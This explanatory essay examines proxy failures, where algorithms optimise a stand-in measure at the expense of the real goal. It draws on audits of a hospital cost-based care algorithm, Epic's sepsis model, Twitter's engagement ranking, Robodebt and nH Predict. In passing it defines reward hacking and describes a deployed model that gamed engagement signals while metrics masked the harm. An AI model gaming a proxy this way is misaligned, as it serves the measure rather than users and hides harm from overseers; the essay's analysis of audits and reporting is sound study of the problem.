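# How harms from algorithms that optimise a proxy have come to light, and what this implies for reporting rules

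## Telling a proxy failure from other kinds of algorithmic error

A proxy failure is a harm that arises because an algorithm does well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while the goal itself suffers. Such stand-ins are common. Health systems in the United States use software that picks patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs. Social media companies order posts by the clicks and viewing time they attract, and education authorities judge teaching by test scores. These measures stand in for illness, satisfaction and good teaching, which are much harder to record.

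A proxy is the quantity that an algorithm's builders set it to predict or increase, as a stand-in for its intended goal. The intended goal is what the system is supposed to serve, such as health need. A yardstick is a measure of the intended goal that does not depend on the proxy, so that someone can compare the two. An operator is an organisation that builds, sells or uses the algorithm. There are often several operators, and it can matter a good deal which of them knew what.

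John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, proposed the term "proxy failure" for a family of effects that includes Goodhart's law, the best-known of them, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where colonial officials paid a bounty for rats' tails and residents responded by breeding rats. On their account, proxy and goal diverge because rewarding or selecting on the proxy creates pressure that drives them apart. The wider sense of the term also covers gaps that existed before anyone optimised the proxy. A hospital's cost records, for example, can diverge from illness even if no patient games them. The distinction makes little difference to someone looking for the harm, since the numbers look good either way. It matters more for the remedy, because a better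 proxy is more likely to stay good if it isn't under that pressure.

Machine-learning researchers study a problem closely related to proxy failure, called "reward hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as an agent performing well on a proxy reward and poorly on the true one.

Using a proxy is not evidence of bad design, because the goal itself can seldom be measured directly. John and colleagues give three reasons: many goals cannot feasibly be observed, nobody can foresee every situation in which the measure will be used, and choosing consistently among options means ranking them, which in practice requires a single number.

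### Two patients and one place

Suppose a care programme has one free place and two candidates, A and B. Each has three chronic conditions of the same severity, so they are equally ill. A costs the insurer $10,000 a year. B, who lives far from the clinic and misses appointments, costs $6,000. A model predicts next year's costs perfectly, and the programme gives the place to A because A's predicted costs are higher.

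In this pair, the model always picks A, whereas a coin toss would pick B half the time. The harm looks slight in a single pair because a coin toss would also leave one of them out. Suppose cost rises in proportion to illness, so that each condition adds about $3,333 to A's bill and $2,000 to B's. With four conditions, B would cost $8,000 and still rank below A, who has three and costs about $10,000. B would need more than five conditions to rank above A.

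The operator's usual checks show nothing wrong. The accuracy check compares predicted with actual cost, and the error is zero for both patients. The uptime monitor shows that the server responds to every request, and the error log is empty. All three checks are working correctly, but they test the system against its specification, which is to predict cost. Improving the model's predictions would not help either, because a less accurate model, with random errors of several thousand dollars, would at least sometimes put B first.

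*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a proxy test "sound" for a goal when every output that passes the test also meets the goal. One counterexample is enough to show that a test is unsound, and patients A and B provide one. The model passes the accuracy check in full but ranks A above B, who is sicker. The error becomes visible when the costs are compared with a yardstick, such as the number of chronic conditions in the medical records. B has four conditions and costs of $8,000, while A has three conditions and costs of $10,000. An analyst who had only the cost data would see no problem.

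*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) expresses the discrepancy between goal and proxy as ξ in the equation G = M + ξ, where G is the intended goal and M is the proxy. Dividing each patient's cost by A's $3,333 per condition puts cost and illness on the same scale. In the original pair, where both patients have three conditions, A's proxy value is 3 and the discrepancy is zero, while B's proxy value is 1.8 and the discrepancy is 1.2. Random discrepancies of that size would have added noise to the ranking, but here they always fall on people like B, and the proxy always understates how ill they are.

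Cost and illness would still correlate across thousands of patients, which is why a sensible designer might choose cost as a proxy for illness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI systems fail, explains that this is weak reassurance because a positive correlation in past data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected target value. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always worsen the target outcome.

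The care programme is milder than the bad cases in the formal literature. In the "strong" version of Goodhart's law, the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises, and in the "weak" version the two stop correlating. In the care programme, picking expensive patients still picks ill ones on average, so an investigator who looks only for a collapse in the overall outcome would miss the problem.

Something similar happens in live systems. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), a preprint on software that handles around a billion events a day, reports a model that had learned a narrow pattern which reliably raised engagement signals, such as clicks, comments, shares or viewing time. The problem took one to two weeks to detect because short-term metrics masked it and nobody was monitoring how varied the outputs were. This is one preprint's own account, and the lag is probably near the short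 end, since engineers with full access to a system can find such problems more easily than outsiders can.

### Three tests for counting a case

A case counts as a proxy failure if it meets three conditions:

1. The operator built the system to predict or increase a measurable quantity.
2. The system's users, or its stated purpose, wanted something else.
3. The harm came from the gap between the two and not from a malfunction.

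The condition about purpose is the hardest to apply. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists four causes of failure in metrics: difficulty finding data that suit the task, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations in ways that create perverse incentives, and confusion about the goal. If an operator never settled what it wanted, people will dispute any standard used to judge the algorithm, and any finding based on that standard. The best evidence of purpose is a statement written before the dispute began, in a contract, a programme description or a public announcement.

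*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case of proxy failure. The healthcare algorithm it examines was meant to predict complex health needs, but its target was cost. Its cost predictions were fairly accurate, yet patients with equal scores differed in health.

A coding bug fails the third test. Suppose a script reads late bills as zero, so the model predicts a cost of $0 for B. When B's real cost turns out to be $6,000, the accuracy check shows an error of $6,000, an engineer corrects the line, and the predictions meet the specification again. To tell a bug from a proxy failure, one can ask whether the harm would remain if every component worked exactly as its builders specified.

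Bad data are harder to rule out. If some of B's bills were missing from both the records used to train the model and those used to check it, the accuracy check would compare two matching wrong numbers and show no error. B's low recorded cost would then be a clerical error, which an investigator could discover only from the original bills.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a borderline case of proxy failure. It was meant to find and recover welfare overpayments that the government suspected came from under-reported earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a recipient's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year, then compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the averaged figure was higher, officials treated the difference as a sign of under-reporting.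 Recipients who could not rebut this inference received a demand for repayment.

A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half on benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 over 26 fortnights, so the rule finds $500 of undeclared earnings in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, a total of $6,500 that she did not earn while on benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, notes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that averaging did not produce accurate results.

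Robodebt meets the conditions about purpose and malfunction, because the government said it wanted to recover real overpayments and the harm came from the method working as designed. It does not meet the remaining condition. Averaged income stood in for actual fortnightly income, but the software calculated it simply by dividing annual income by 26. It did not learn to predict anything or adjust itself to increase anything.

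Robodebt's software applied one fixed formula regardless of how much money it recovered, so it was not optimising that amount. The officials and ministers behind the scheme may well have been. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) links the scheme to a political culture that treated social services as a source of budget savings, which suggests that averaging was a means of increasing the money recovered.

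Robodebt's error was visible in a single file, because one recipient's payslips could prove a debt wrong. B's bill of $6,000 is correct to the cent, and B's file alone shows no sign of a problem. A law on automated decisions could still easily cover both kinds of system. The Parliament of Australia's committee chapter *Automated decision-making* notes that such decision-making is older than AI and includes traditional systems that calculate a payment by formula.

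### When the proxy serves the owner

The strongest conceptual objection is that the word "failure" can make a company's decision look like an accident. A social media company sells advertising, and more engaged users see more advertisements. If posts that anger people keep them scrolling, a ranking system that favours those posts is doing what its owner wants. Users and the wider society are harmed, much as people downstream are harmed by a factory's waste, because the company has put its revenue ahead of their interests.

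Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has "direct alignment" when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and "social alignment" when they are consistent with the goals of society, counting everyone the system affects. In one example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and does not change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment only, since the system achieved the goal he gave it. In another example, which they use to discuss direct alignment, Mark builds the same model with the same target but is dismayed to learn of the polarisation.

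The objection also applies outside social media. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that the care programmes they studied exist at least partly to reduce costs, so a manufacturer could say that predicting cost was reasonable.

One reply is that the second test concerns users and stated purposes, and an owner's private motive does not settle either. If a company tells people that its feed exists to connect them with friends, and the feed does something else, there is a gap whether or not it is profitable. John and colleagues allow for this, observing that a proxy failure at one level of a system can serve the goal of an entity higher up. Another reply is that engagement is often a proxy for the owner as well. Long-term revenue depends on people staying, and a company that maximises this week's clicks may be driving them away.

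These replies justify continuing to consider such cases, but they do not defeat the objection. The same system can fail its users and suit its owner, and calling it a failure describes it from the users' side. The objection does, however, change the evidence an investigator needs. To show that users were badly served, an investigator needs only the proxy, a yardstick and the gap between them, and an outsider with the right data can sometimes assemble all three. To show a deliberate trade-off, the investigator also needs evidence that testing the algorithm's outputs cannot provide: what the operator knew and when, which alternatives it turned down, and what it was telling users and regulators in the meantime.

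A failure also becomes a choice once the company notices the harm and keeps the system running. Disputes such as the one over Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking of posts therefore depend heavily on dated documents. The distinction also affects reporting rules, which have to make operators measure the harm if they don't know about it. If they do know, the measurements already exist and the problem is getting operators to disclose them.

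### Detection, diagnosis and publication

Discovering a proxy failure involves three separate stages. Detection is when someone first notices that something is wrong. Diagnosis means showing that the proxy causes the harm, rather than a bug or bad data. Publication is when the finding reaches people outside the operator. A channel is a route by which a failure becomes known, such as an audit, a leak or a lawsuit, and it may lead to only one of these stages. B's doctor might notice that very sick patients keep missing out on the programme but have no access to the scores. An analyst at the insurer could make the diagnosis in an afternoon but be bound by confidentiality.

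Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) found a comparable division in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. They describe six phases, starting with discovery, diagnosis and dissemination, and stress that real cases skip phases or return to earlier ones. Their "diagnosis" is looser, covering any further evidence about a system and its effects. They chose cases partly for the amount of public documentation, so the study omits failures that never became public.

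Detecting a harm and diagnosing its cause can take very different amounts of effort. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home care hours of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They could see without any expertise that they had lost hours, and one of them wrote to ask the state to turn the system off. But nobody in the state could explain the cut. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court had invalidated it. In Missouri, legal aid organisations, outside researchers and home care nurses had to work together to diagnose the problem with a proposed algorithm. They filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how it would affect them.

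The stages can also come in an unexpected order. With Robodebt, the legal part of the diagnosis came before there was any harm to detect. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with social security law, according to Royal Commission findings that the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, and the scheme began operating in 2015. Public criticism had built up by the end of 2016, and the welfare scholar Peter Whiteford warned about the averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. The scheme ran until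 shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the legislation.

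## Auditing a score against the outcome it stands for

Unlike a mistaken Robodebt demand, a mismatch between a patient's risk score and the illness it stands for appears only when someone compares many patients. An algorithmic audit is an organised way of making that comparison. When the auditor can measure the intended goal afterwards, the work has five steps:

1. Obtain the scores that the algorithm gave to real people.
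2. Choose a yardstick for the intended goal and measure it for the same people.
3. Compare groups of people who have the same score. If the score serves its purpose, their average results on the yardstick should match.
4. Trace any gap to the label, which is the quantity the builders trained the model to predict. Repeat the comparison with the label in place of the yardstick.
5. Train a new model on another label, with the same data and method, and see whether the gap shrinks.

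Patients like A cost about $3,333 per condition and patients like B about $2,000, so at a predicted cost of $10,000, those like A have three conditions and those like B have five. When patients with the same score differ in illness but not in cost, the gap points to the choice of cost as the label. If they differed in cost too, the auditor would first have to look for a bug, bad data or a badly fitted model.

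### The cost score at one hospital

Obermeyer and colleagues took all of these steps with a commercial algorithm that was already in use. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm's scores to choose patients for a care management programme, which offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

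The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for enrolment. Those above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

Researchers have proposed many definitions of bias in a score, and some of them cannot hold at the same time. Obermeyer and colleagues chose one related to calibration, because it fitted the way the hospital used the score. The test is

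E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where Y is an outcome, R is the risk score, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. E[Y | R, W] is the average outcome among White patients with a given score. If the two averages are equal at every score, the score means the same thing for both groups. The equation does not specify Y, and the result depends heavily on what the auditor puts there.

The algorithm failed the audit when Y was health. The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year that the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8.

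The algorithm passed the audit, or very nearly did, when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can hold because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in costs a year. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to rank Black patients below equally ill White patients, even though race was not among its inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the lower spending, such as transport, competing demands from work and child care, and distrust of the health system. They do not establish which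 of these applied at the hospital, but the cost gap explains the lower ranking whatever its cause.

To estimate how the gap affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated swapping patients at the threshold. If the Black patient just below it had more chronic conditions than the White patient just above it, the two changed places. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap, but a working model would probably achieve a smaller one, because the simulation used conditions that patients were known to have, whereas a real programme has to predict them.

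### Retraining on another label

The comparison with cost suggested that the label was at fault. To check this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same training method, left out race, and differed only in the label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

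The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. It shows how much of each outcome they accounted for and what share of them were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

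Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group accounted for only somewhat less of the hospital's total costs, about the same share of its avoidable costs, and more of the illness. Only the label differed between the models, so it must explain the change in whom they selected. This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison, which could show only that a gap existed on one measure and not on another.

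The experiment also bears on a common defence of such systems, that a person makes the final decision. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors had extra information about each patient but corrected little of the problem.

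The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored data, and in 2019 the two sides still hoped to put an improved version into use.

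### What access made possible

Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the problem because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, and knew the label it was trained to predict. Health records showed that patients with equal scores were not equally ill, but with those records alone, the researchers could only have guessed why. The builders might, for example, have trained the model on too few Black patients. The cost records made that explanation unlikely, because the model predicted Black patients' costs about as well as White patients'. Having the inputs let the researchers build alternative models and compare them.

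All of this came through a customer of the manufacturer. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer during the study, took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. A hospital that buys an algorithm has both the scores and the medical records, so it can often support an audit without the seller's cooperation. This matters for reporting rules because the organisation best placed to detect a proxy failure may be the one that uses the algorithm rather than the one that built it.

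A drawback of this arrangement is that outsiders cannot rerun the original analysis on the real data, because the medical records are confidential. The researchers published their code with a synthetic dataset instead. The manufacturer's replication partly makes up for this, because a company has little reason to confirm a damaging finding about its own product unless the finding is sound.

### Counted diagnoses as a yardstick

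Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of illness because a condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it. People who receive less care tend to have both lower costs and fewer recorded diagnoses, so this measure may share some of the proxy's bias. In the hospital's data, White patients averaged 4.94 outpatient visits a year and Black patients 4.31.

If fewer visits meant that doctors missed more of Black patients' conditions, the true gap was wider than the one the audit found. But Black patients also had more emergency visits and hospital stays, and staff may record additional conditions on those occasions, so the true gap could instead be narrower.

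Obermeyer and colleagues therefore used a second measure of health, biomarkers from laboratory tests and vital signs. At any given score, Black patients were less healthy than White patients on these measures too. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical research, the researchers estimated that these gaps implied differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. Blood test results do not depend on how a doctor codes a visit, although they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered. Because the two measures of health have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it much less likely that the gap is an artefact of record-keeping.

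Illness is itself a proxy, because the programme is supposed to reach the patients who will benefit most from it, and these may not be the sickest. Health systems assume that they are, because estimating how much each patient would gain is harder and requires evidence about cause and effect. The audit relies on the same assumption, so it shows that the algorithm ranked patients poorly by need, but not whether ranking by need is the best way to allocate places.

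### When the first finding is weak prediction

Unlike the score in the hospital audit, which predicted its label well, a widely used sepsis model seemed to predict badly when audits of it began. The role of its label became clear only later.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model is a warning tool from Epic Systems, whose medical records software many US hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. It measured the tool's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis receives a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1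 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

An Epic spokesperson, quoted in the trade publication TechTarget, objected that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. The spokesperson also pointed to 183 patients whom the model would probably have caught and staff might have missed. The threshold objection is partly valid for the alert figures, but it does not affect the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

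A low AUC does not show why a model predicts poorly. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the onset at the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The label therefore stood for sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, whereas hospitals wanted a warning before then. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, since the disagreement was about how to define sepsis and its timing.

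A later audit tested this explanation by scoring the model's predictions up to different points in the hospital stay. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the results for 77,000 adults, of whom nearly 5% had sepsis. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so the model seems to have been picking up their suspicions.

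Some decline is expected, because the early signs of sepsis are vague and early prediction is harder for any model. But results for the second version of Epic's model suggest that this doesn't fully explain the decline. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, the new version's AUC was 0.82 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.80 before clinicians showed signs of having recognised it, so early prediction was evidently possible with the hospital's data.

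It is still unclear how much of the original weakness came from the label. Wong, Currey and colleagues list the choice of label as one possible cause, along with the use of antibiotics as an input and limited transfer between hospitals. The antibiotic input could cause trouble even with a perfect label, because a prescription reflects what a doctor already thinks. None of these audits retrained the original model with only the label changed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with theirs.

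The second version does not provide that experiment either. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, but also changed the type of model and had it trained locally at each hospital. Across the four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. These figures show an improvement, but not how much of it came from the new label.

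The sepsis model is therefore probably a proxy failure, though this has not been fully established. The audits justified caution about using the model, but Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study.

### Auditing Twitter from outside

Hospital researchers can work with a customer that holds the relevant records. The operator of a social media platform usually holds all the records, so outsiders have to collect their own. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for Twitter (now X) in February 2023.

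Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet. In April 2023 it used ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's experiments had shown that users spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological one, so the system was succeeding by the proxy. The researchers wanted to know whether it also showed people what they said they wanted to see.

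The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through an online platform for paid tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and hid them behind an overlay. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's programming interface to collect the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

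The researchers did not have the algorithm's scores, so they could not compare people or posts with equal scores. Instead, they used the chronological tweets to compare what the algorithm chose with what the same person would have seen without it. This controls for the accounts that people choose to follow. Without that control, users' own choices can make an algorithm look responsible for what they see, a problem that also complicated early research on YouTube's recommendations.

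Milli and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings for the chronological tweets. Participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 SD higher overall, but 0.18 SD lower among political tweets. The audit therefore found that engagement ranking gave users a small benefit overall and a somewhat larger loss on political content.

The political tweets help to explain the loss. Authors' anger was 0.75 SD higher in the political tweets that the algorithm selected than in the chronological ones, and readers' anger was 0.37 SD higher. The algorithm also selected more tweets that were hostile to the reader's political opponents, and its selection made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about those opponents. With the algorithm's selection, readers reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness. The researchers had expected readers to be happier and less angry,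 on the theory that good feelings bring people back. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they are unlikely to have picked out these effects after seeing the data.

They also tried something close to the relabelling experiment. From the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated, they built a new timeline of the ten that the participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement timeline. Most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents and hostility towards the participant's own side. The share of tweets hostile to the other side stayed about the same. A ranking that satisfies users better may therefore do little for the targets of that hostility, or for society.

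This exercise was exploratory and limited, because the algorithm had already chosen about half of the tweets in the pool, and a platform could choose from far more. The audit shows that Twitter's system selected content that users would not have got from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, but it cannot separate the effect of the engagement target from the effects of other parts of the system. Only the platform could do that, by changing the target and leaving everything else the same.

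The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. People who rate 20 tweets for a survey may react differently from people who scroll past them. What they say they want is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, since someone may enjoy an angry political argument and prefer not to admit it. The study measured immediate reactions at one point in time, so it cannot show lasting effects on attitudes. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups, but those experiments could not capture the important possibility that ranking changes what people write.

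An audit of this kind costs little relative to what it reveals, and outsiders can do it. But unless the law gives researchers a right to the data, the audit depends on volunteers and on a programming interface that the company controls.

### How audits go wrong

The most basic problem is a lack of outcome data. An auditor with only scores can compare how often different groups receive high ones, but this can be badly misleading. In the hospital data, Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' was at the 50th. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the group above the enrolment threshold. On these figures alone, the algorithm appears to favour Black patients, and an auditor can see that it disadvantages them only with a measure of how ill the patients were.

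Outcome data can also mislead if the score has influenced them. Suppose the care programme works and lowers its patients' blood pressure. Patients with high scores would then become healthier, and an audit could mistake correct predictions for errors. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. With sepsis, the effect could make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and under the definition in the 2026 study these orders help to establish that the patient had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

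The measure used to audit a score can also share the proxy's bias. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. That evaluation could not have shown that cost was the wrong target. Similarly, recorded crime partly reflects where police look for it, so an auditor who checks a crime prediction against later police records may only repeat the bias in the original data.

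The 2026 sepsis results warrant some caution for this reason. Epic trained the second version on the Sepsis-3 definition, and the audit used the same definition to measure performance. The original version was trained on a different label, so the comparison may have favoured the second. The definition also counts only patients who received a culture and antibiotics, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated, for whom a warning would have been most valuable. Doctors could find some of them by reviewing medical charts, though this would be slow and expensive for a study of this size.

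Results from a single site may not hold elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's original model in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than random guessing, to 0.83, which is high enough to be useful. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies covering 922,754 cases and reports an AUC of 0.65, close to the Michigan figure. It also finds that chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. The first Michigan audit was therefore right about the typical hospital, but nobody could have known that from its data alone.

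The choice of what to count makes a similar difference. For the second version of the sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert turned out to have sepsis. When each prediction was counted separately, only 2% to 4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. A hospital deciding whom to watch during a stay would find the per-patient figure more useful, but the per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

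Finally, an audit covers only people who have reliable scores. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's predictions during a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available. The 2026 study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available, so its accuracy figures do not apply to them. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another.

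## What journalists found from outside, and how

Unlike the hospital auditors, reporters seldom have a score, the label it was trained to predict and a later outcome for each of thousands of people. They usually piece together evidence from people the system affects, staff who work with it, public records and tests on the live system.

Affected people are good at detecting harm. A patient whose insurer stops paying knows it at once, but may not know that software played any part. Nursing home managers and legal aid lawyers see many patients, so they can notice a pattern. Neither group can normally diagnose the cause, because they don't know what the software predicts or how the operator uses it.

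Current and former staff often know how an operator uses an algorithm, and some can prove it with documents, as in the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting on Facebook. They can help a reporter work out much of what caused a harm, although staff who use a system may not know how its builders trained it.

Reporters can use public records, such as court rulings, appeal statistics and data that agencies release on request, to detect harms. These records can also help diagnose the cause if they contain both the score and a sound measure of the outcome. Testing a live system by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs can reveal a skew, but usually not the reason for it. Reporters can publish based on any of these sources, so they often publish before anyone has completed the diagnosis.

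### How a predicted stay became a limit

Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Medicare Advantage plans are a taxpayer-funded alternative run by private insurers. Their coverage includes post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that people need after leaving hospital.

In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, Bob Herman, a reporter at the health news outlet STAT, describes how he learned of the problem. In November 2022, a source who ran nursing homes was complaining to him about payment denials and mentioned in passing that the insurer attributed them to an algorithm that gave patients only 17 days. Herman took this to Casey Ross, a colleague who covered technology. The problem had therefore shown up in a nursing home's accounts before either reporter knew of it.

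Ross and Herman's four articles, collected by the Pulitzer Prizes as *Finalist* (2023), describe the algorithm, nH Predict. A case manager at naviHealth, the company that supplies it, enters a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The software finds similar people among six million past patients and estimates the new patient's length of stay in a nursing home and discharge date. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Humana and several regional insurers also used naviHealth to manage care.

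The proxy is how long past patients stayed. The goal is to provide care for as long as a patient needs it under Medicare's rules, which typically allow up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the hospital audit, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on family support, how accessible a patient's home is and what the patient can afford. In the data, someone who left because their money ran out can look like someone who recovered quickly.

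The first article, in March 2023, relied heavily on court filings and other records. Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, received an estimate of 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate while asserting that she had recovered enough. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". In another case, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's care shortly after her predicted 15 days, although her doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks. The bill came to almost $40,000, and a judge ordered the insurer to pay for all her treatment.

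Rulings like these can be used to check only one patient's case at a time, because the judge considers need under Medicare's rules and can ignore the prediction. Walter's file also connects the prediction to the denial, a connection few patients could have found themselves. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, told STAT that she often saw the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint.

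For the next two articles, Ross and Herman relied mainly on evidence from inside the company. In July they drew on internal messages and interviews with five former employees. In messages from 2021, staff complained that reviewers had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. Several of the former employees thought the algorithm was helpful but objected to how managers applied it, which they said had changed after UnitedHealth took over.

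The November article contained the strongest evidence, internal documents that set targets for case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. For 2023, naviHealth tightened the target to less than 1%. Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, spoke under her own name.

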